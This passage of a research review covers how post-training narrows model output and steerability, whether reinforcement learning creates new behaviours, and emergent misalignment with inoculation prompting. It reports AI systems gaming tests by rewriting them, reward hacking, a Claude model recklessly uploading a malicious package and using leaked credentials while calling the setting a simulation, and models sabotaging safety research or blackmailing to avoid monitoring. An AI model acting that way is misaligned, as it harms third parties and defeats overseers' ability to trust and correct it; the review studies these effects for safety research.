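Another possible cause is the format of Think models' responses, because reasoning in writing before answering might lead every sample to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered at once.

Removing the model's reasoning barely changed diversity on GSM8K (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, compared with 0.172 for the base model), but it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On HumanEval, removing reasoning lowered diversity from 0.117 to 0.060. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the weights. Reasoning helped the model carry out its usual approach correctly, but removing it did not bring back other approaches.

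When the model summarised Reddit posts, switching off reasoning doubled diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts the paper's claim that no task regained variety. However, the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%. Some of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar format, since nobody had trained these models to answer after an empty reasoning block.

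### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost diversity came from removing errors. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity across all responses with the fall among correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. For example, if overall diversity fell by 0.30 and diversity among correct answers fell by 0.15, half of the loss would be real narrowing and half would come from removing errors.

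The split varied widely between tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints on its response, 83% of the lost variety was real narrowing. Many good responses can satisfy such a constraint, and post-training removed much of that variety. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and below 10% on HumanEval. The base model rarely solved a HumanEval problem, so most of its variety there came from incorrect solutions.

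The MBPP figure is uncertain. In the published averages for the final Think model, diversity falls from 0.291 to 0.089 over all responses and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct ones, so about 65% of the loss would be real narrowing. Correct MBPP solutions also became more alike in structure, with the mean distance between their syntax trees falling from 0.93 to 0.59. On HumanEval, that distance fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. The contrast between instruction following and HumanEval is therefore well supported, but results differ between coding tasks.

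When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling it repeatedly is less useful. Developers can often improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. With 16 samples on GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 percentage points to Think's 93%. This is partly because Think had less room to improve, and partly because near-identical samples provide little independent evidence.

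### Whether a prompt can bring lost views back

The Olmo 3 measurements describe what models produce when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective. A view that has disappeared from those samples might still appear if the prompt asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models towards one side of a value disagreement and then instructing them to take the other side.

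Dierking and colleagues used a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday choices, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

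Their tests distinguish three things. The default is the side a model picks when the prompt doesn't specify a perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which it picks the requested side when told to follow a stated principle. Recognition is the share on which it identifies the answer that matches a described principle. For steerability and recognition, a question counts only if the model succeeds for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1.

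| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because each dimension has one run in each direction. The loss was just as large on questions about work and family, which the models had never trained on.

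A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits or because it has learned to pick its usual answer. In most failures, the model also failed a test of recognising which answer fits. Dierking and colleagues then trained the narrowed models only to recognise which answer matches a principle, and steerability returned after a small number of updates. They caution that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so some of the gain may come from transfer between similar tasks. A second dataset, of political survey questions, also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. One-sided training on it reduced steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

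Post-training can produce a strong default without a large loss of steerability. When Dierking and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every KL penalty weight they tested. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. A developer could therefore get nearly the same default behaviour with very different losses of steerability and recognition, and could not detect the difference by testing the default alone.

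Their RLHF runs also support the prediction that preference training magnifies majorities. Under the weakest penalty, when preference labels were split 75 to 25, the default moved to the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it did so on 70%.

The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well the Llama answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 7 is full compliance and 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Late in training, the models chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the instruction, but their written answers to the same questions still leaned towards the requested side.

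The main results come from single training runs on one benchmark, whose questions GPT-4 wrote. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained with a mixture of aims. The scoring compares the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, but the Llama models were trained on full sentences, and in three of the twelve SFT runs they ended up giving the letters almost no probability. This does not explain the result, because steerability was still at most 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

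### Training that keeps variety

Ordinary preference training prefers the highest-scoring response and rejects the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only this choice. DivPO samples a pool of responses, prefers the rarest of the good ones and rejects the most common of the bad ones. It addresses the lack of variety seen in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the name Astrid to more than a tenth of the random characters it invented. DivPO increased the diversity of the characters' names, birthplaces and occupations by up to 45.6% compared with DPO that also trained on freshly sampled responses.

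*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a form of RL that lets users request varied responses. During training, the system prompt gives the model one of six role numbers. The more a response differs from the most similar response under another number, the larger its bonus, but it gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Users who want a single ordinary answer leave out the role number. With Qwen3-8B and reasoning switched off, semantic diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO.

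That score is close to the quantity the bonus rewards. A different measure, based on whether one response implies another, rose less, from 0.400 to 0.472. The gain also depended on the task, and diversity barely changed when the model had to propose new scientific papers. A version trained on the diversity bonus alone, without the quality threshold, gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy fell sharply when the prompt included a role number.

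Neither method lets a developer decide which views should appear and how often. Dierking and colleagues propose a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives. If *p* is the share of a perspective at the ordinary KL-regularised optimum and *q* is its target share, the new optimum gives it a share proportional to

p^(1−w) · q^w

where *w* rises from 0 towards 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose reward training would favour one view 99 to 1 and the target is an even split. With *w* at 0.5, the ratio becomes the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay as reward training would set them.

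In a preliminary test, researchers trained a model to favour one side of one cultural dimension and to express a mix of views on another. The model's default moved to the rewarded side on the first dimension. On the second, it moved closer to the target mix, with KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. The practical version of the method matches the mix across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target while answering each question one-sidedly.

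### Narrow output and unwanted behaviour

The Olmo 3 study's most relevant result for removing unwanted behaviours comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The Think model lost 79% of the base model's diversity on these questions. First-attempt accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 samples fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception, so their more uniform answers are often wrong.

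Average diversity is also too coarse to show whether a rare behaviour has gone. The coding agent rewrites a failing test once in 1,000 responses. Removing all of those responses would lower the mean distance between responses by at most about 0.002, even if they lay at a distance of 1 from all the others. Post-training lowered the mean distance by about 0.20 on average across the Olmo 3 tasks. A drop of that size could occur while the agent kept rewriting tests at the same rate, or even did so more often.

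In the steering experiments, the models could still argue in free-form answers for the side of a value question they had been trained to avoid, and that side returned quickly after recognition training. This suggests that the one-sided training had suppressed the view rather than erased it. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results could wrongly conclude that it was gone. The training also made the models worse at recognising the view, which would be a harmful side effect if the unwanted behaviour were something like deception.

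## Whether reinforcement learning adds behaviours the base model lacked

Filtering pretraining data can only remove what a model would have learned from that data. If reinforcement learning (RL) can produce behaviours that the base model would practically never show, a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data could still acquire unwanted ones later. Researchers have mostly studied whether RL can do this using mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check each response. Some conclude that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find, while others have found cases where RL seems to produce new ones.

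### Base models catch up with more attempts

The best-known evidence for the reliability view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used pass@k to compare models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

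With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

They also measured the perplexity of the RL-trained model's responses under the base model, which is a measure of how improbable each token is on average. The responses were about as probable as the base model's most typical ones. However, the test used only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely produce.

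By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier point that supervised fine-tuning can train a model on text it would almost never have sampled itself.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and leave open whether much larger runs would change it. Their coding and visual tests started from models that had already received some post-training, so only the mathematics tests compare RL with a true base model.

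A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training did add something, since 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient grading that removed most of the effect of formatting.

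### Why an unsolved problem gives no signal

Many of these results come from GRPO. For a response with reward *r*, the size of the update depends on its advantage within the group sampled for the same prompt:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of eight sampled responses is correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the correct response has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training therefore makes the correct response more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct response.

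*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) finds this effect in physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. Through RL, Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms for which under 0.5% of the base model's samples were correct, and all 10 for which over 10% were correct. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this limit.

Theory also supports such a limit. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that a base model that does little better than random guessing on a problem may need exponentially many training steps to improve. If rewards depend only on final outcomes, any post-training algorithm may need exponentially many reward checks, in the worst case, to improve much on the base model.

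### Curriculum RL

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to turn unsolved problems into useful training material. Their method runs for three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, repeated with three random seeds. The average position of the first correct answer determines the problem's difficulty.
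2. A stronger model writes worked solutions for about 20 problems, half of them solved only after many attempts and half just out of reach. The model in training imitates these solutions.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of difficulty that mixes hard problems with enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Cai and colleagues tested five models on two years of AIME, a US school mathematics competition, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts, averaged over the three benchmarks.

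| Starting model | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Average | 49.0 | 48.5 | 58.8 |

Average first-attempt accuracy rose from 8.0% to 12.8% with ordinary RL and to 17.5% with the curriculum. Ordinary RL raised average pass@k at low k but not at high k, as in Yue and colleagues' results, while the curriculum raised it at both. Of 538 problems that the starting models never solved in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while about 38 problems went from solvable to unsolved. These counts are less certain than the averages, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its pass rates imply 53.

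The result doesn't show that reward alone enabled the models to solve new problems. The worked solutions come from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training a model to imitate a stronger one helps. The main comparison doesn't include a model given the solutions without RL, or one given the curriculum without the solutions. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model had already learned to write out long reasoning, yet it solved only 15% of MATH500 on its first attempt. Many of these failures may have come from cut-off responses or an unfamiliar answer format, and training can fix both without teaching any new mathematics.

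Other methods add information that a pass-or-fail reward lacks. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before RL begins. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial credit, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned from problems it had failed in all 16 attempts.

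### How small steps add up

A model can learn to solve a problem that gives it no training signal, because training on other problems changes the same weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain this with arithmetic in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a task takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the task 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it completes the task 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time, even though no complete solution ever earned a reward.

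One study tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) adds behaviours the base model lacked, using invented algebraic systems such as a code for moves along a line. The training problems each used a single operation, while the test problems required two to five. Of the test problems that the models failed in all 128 samples before RL, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but their five-step example is weak evidence for that. At a starting success rate of 0.24%, 128 samples would include a success about 27% of the time, and a few thousand would almost certainly include one. Longer tasks support the claim better. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 30% of the time, the starting probability of completing it is about 1 in 29 billion, and raising each step to 95% increases that to 36%. One side can accurately say that RL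 only made existing steps more reliable, and the other that the complete behaviour went from practically absent to common.

Long runs can also move a model further from its starting point than the KL penalty indicates. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), prolonged training sometimes became unstable, and the researchers restarted it with the latest model as the new reference. The penalty then measured distance from that model rather than from the original.

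### New procedures from known parts

Researchers need to know what was in the pretraining data to show that RL built something new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled that data in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The pretraining text applied one rule at a time. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time.

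During RL the model began to combine rules into steps that never appeared in the pretraining data, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a". These combined steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but the RL-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

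RL reliably produced combined steps only if the pretraining text contained several shortening steps in a row. When the text contained the same proportion of shortening steps but they were scattered, the new procedures mostly did not emerge.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one component at a time. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with up to 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model also correctly used one type of combined step on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that step. This suggests it had learned more than a fixed list of shortcuts.

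The evidence from tool use is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The original was slightly better with one attempt, which reverses the usual pattern. The RL-trained model solved only five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. On mathematics problems not used in training, each model solved three that the other missed, so a difference of this size could easily be noise. Zhai and colleagues think the gain came from reweighting strategies the model already had.

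### Why failures cannot prove absence

In all these experiments, a problem counts as unsolved after a limited number of failures. By the 3/n rule given earlier, a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, and one that fails all 1,024 could have a rate of up to 0.3%. In the partial-credit experiment, the problems were chosen because the model had failed all 16 trials, but its measured success rate on them was 0.4%.

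Selecting problems by their results can also exaggerate a gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a base model and its RL-trained version both failed in all 16 samples, but that a third system solved at least once. The third system's accuracy on these problems fell from 9.4% in those samples to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples. Its earlier score was partly luck, so the paper does not count these problems as evidence of a new ability.

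Whether a base model solves a problem also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, which often help such models answer in the right form. With a different prompt, the models might have produced solutions that they otherwise missed.

Abdulsalam and colleagues have the strongest evidence of novelty because they could inspect the training text as well as the samples. There were no successes in 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems, which puts the average success rate across them below about 1 in 11,000 but doesn't show that it is zero. For a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, though, the exact starting probability matters less than whether a filter could have prevented the result. In this experiment, the training text contained no examples of the combined steps to filter out, only the ordinary rules that the model needed for everything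 else.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning reward without doing the intended task. The coding agent that rewrites a failing test is an example, if its reward depends only on whether the tests pass. Developers want working code, but they reward passing tests, and tests can pass even when the code doesn't work.

Reinforcement learning can teach a coding agent to cheat even if no pretraining text describes cheating, because the update depends on the sampled response and its score. Suppose the agent changes a test while tidying up a file, and faulty code then passes. Training makes the agent more likely to make that change in similar situations, whatever led to it the first time. Every coding agent needs to open files, edit them and run tests, so filtering the pretraining data can't remove these skills without making the agent useless. Pretraining text about cheating might still make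 the first hack more likely.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Strictly speaking, this is a wrongly learned goal rather than reward hacking, since the agent did collect the coin in training. It still shows that reward can produce an unintended behaviour in an agent that has never learned from text.

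In the rewriting experiment, the reward checked the format and the final symbol, so a response containing an invalid step could still receive the full reward. GRPO nevertheless kept invalid steps fairly rare, because they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Fine-tuning on successful responses alone reproduced many more of them. RL might therefore discourage some cheating, but not a cheat that reliably passes the check, because that cheat would appear mainly in successful attempts.

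It is less clear how readily models learn to hack from reward alone. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI could not produce high rates of hacking in any RL run it could feasibly study. Its measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that passed inadequate tests. Some experiments that did produce high rates gave the model a head start on hacking. For example, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that a 2025 Anthropic study, which found broad misalignment after reward hacking, also trained its model on synthetic documents. Such studies cannot show how often the model would have discovered the hacks unaided.

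### Reckless task pursuit in Claude models

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

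In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

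Anthropic identifies two problems across the incidents: recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing). In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, since the automated auditor running the simulation tries to draw out bad behaviour.

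The investigation found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL and 2.0% late. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic concludes that RL does not appear to reward this behaviour directly. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable.

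Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to break out of restricted test environments more than others. In a simulation of a related attack, no production model attacked the outside target, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. This shows that learned reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. The analysis of training compared stages of RL with each other rather than with the base model, so it does not show how much of the recklessness came from pretraining.

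Anthropic is more confident that it made a mistake by leaving a few tasks out of Mythos 5's training, and says this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In a follow-up experiment, it trained another version from a checkpoint midway through RL, using a broader set of alignment tasks. The checkpoint had a median score of 6 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best. The final Mythos 5 scored 4, and the version trained on the broader set scored 2.

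## Why training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Anthropic left a few tasks out of Claude Mythos 5's training, and this probably affected its behaviour in quite different situations. Researchers have found much larger effects of this sort. A model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance may suggest robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. One explanation is that training on a response changes the character the model simulates, and the character's other traits change with it.

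### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this explanation as the persona selection model in February 2026. Under this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues credit earlier discussions of the idea, between 2022 and 2025, by Andreas, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes, and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist.

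One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give response *y* to prompt *x*. Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. Both are things a nineteenth-century writer might say, though they are otherwise unrelated.

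A stronger version of the idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, much as the theory described earlier treats a user's text as evidence:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Suppose there are three candidate characters, and the training data contain code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for. The numbers here are invented.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two |
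|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 2% | 66% | 7% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 80% | 14% | 53% |

Real training would shift the probabilities in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters might write it 80% of the time. Training on the same code would then leave the probability of each character unchanged.

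The outcome depends on the starting probabilities, which nobody can read off a real model. If carelessness started with a higher probability, the same data would produce a sloppy assistant instead of a malicious one. So the rule is easier to apply after the result is known than before.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly, and named the effect emergent misalignment. Their training data paired 6,000 Python requests with code containing security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after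 fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes.

Training data other than code can also cause the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Answers counted as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so merely odd answers were excluded.

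Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers and found that it became more misaligned as training went on. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, they take the result as a sign that training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as a "bad boy" or by the name of a well-known jailbreak character.

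Rates of misaligned answers differ greatly between models and datasets. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If that were the full explanation, fine-tuning should do little to misalign a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. This is evidence against the loss of refusal training as the main cause, but the model had still learned to be helpful, and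 fine-tuning could have eroded that.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder for the persona rule to explain. Fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. Few people would guess that someone with strange taste in music wishes humanity harm, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picks up malign intent in these answers. That may be right, but if so, human intuitions about character can be a poor guide to the associations a model has learned.

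### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Ordinary training data would contain far more good examples than bad ones. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful chat responses. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions with and without a cue. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

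| Model | Insecure code in the mix | With no cue | With the Python cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be a topic rather than formatting. Another model was trained on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

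When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code instead of chat, mild misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once 75% of the code was insecure. The results may differ because chat examples show good behaviour in a setting that resembles those questions, so a model can learn to behave well in conversation and badly in code. Secure code examples don't teach that distinction.

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models learn conditional personas as well as unconditional ones. The persona selection model can accommodate this because it allows context to influence which version of the Assistant appears. But its rule then has to predict the contexts in which a character will appear as well as the character itself, and it offers no way to predict those contexts.

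### Misalignment from learned reward hacking

In the experiments described so far, developers deliberately supplied bad answers or rewarded them. But in the 2025 Anthropic study mentioned earlier, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. By the persona rule, a character who cheats without being asked is probably subversive in other ways.

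Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated this in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail them. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Three evaluations then tested for misalignment elsewhere. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor ran the third, a set of 101 varied scenarios. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. It rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat.

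Other attempts have found weaker effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. This suggests that how far misalignment spreads depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Hints in the prompt about cheating may matter, because cheating after reading a hint is more deliberate than finding a loophole by chance.

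### Inoculation prompting

If an unrequested bad answer is evidence of bad character, requesting it should remove most of the evidence. Two groups turned this idea into a method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt during training, then leave it out when the model is used.

Tan and colleagues demonstrate the idea with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model both habits, but when every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals and still answered in English. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and the unpopular tastes. With all three, the models still learned the narrow behaviour, but broad misalignment almost disappeared.

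Whether an inoculation prompt works depends on its content. A prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error worked, but a placebo prompt with much the same wording and no mention of errors did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method was much less effective with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

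One proposed mechanism follows from the training loss. For a token with probability *p*, the loss −log *p* pushes up the network's score for that token with a strength of 1 − *p*. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then changes the network less, including how it responds without the instruction.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that drew out a behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate against it better. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating on code, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

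One of their results fits the surprise explanation less well. None of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 7B cheat before training, yet some still inoculated it. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. The prompts might have made cheating more likely, but by too little to show up in samples. If they didn't, surprise is only part of the explanation.

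Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in MacDiarmid's experiments. Jose and Stastny told their model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that never learned to. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues tested other open models and found no measurable benefit.

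The method is sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that it was far less effective against flattery when the prompt told the model to "respond", rather than "behave", as if the user's solution was correct.

Inoculated behaviour can also return. Tan and colleagues revived broad misalignment in an inoculated model with the prompt "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with several datasets. Training on the model's own samples or including written reasoning made this rarer but did not prevent it.

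*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly revived a behaviour put the model in internal states close to those that the inoculated training prompts produced. Similarity of internal states predicted revival better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

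### Inoculation before post-training

An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout the training it protects against. Jose and Stastny tried to replace it with knowledge the model acquires beforehand. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then ran the same RL without the prompt.

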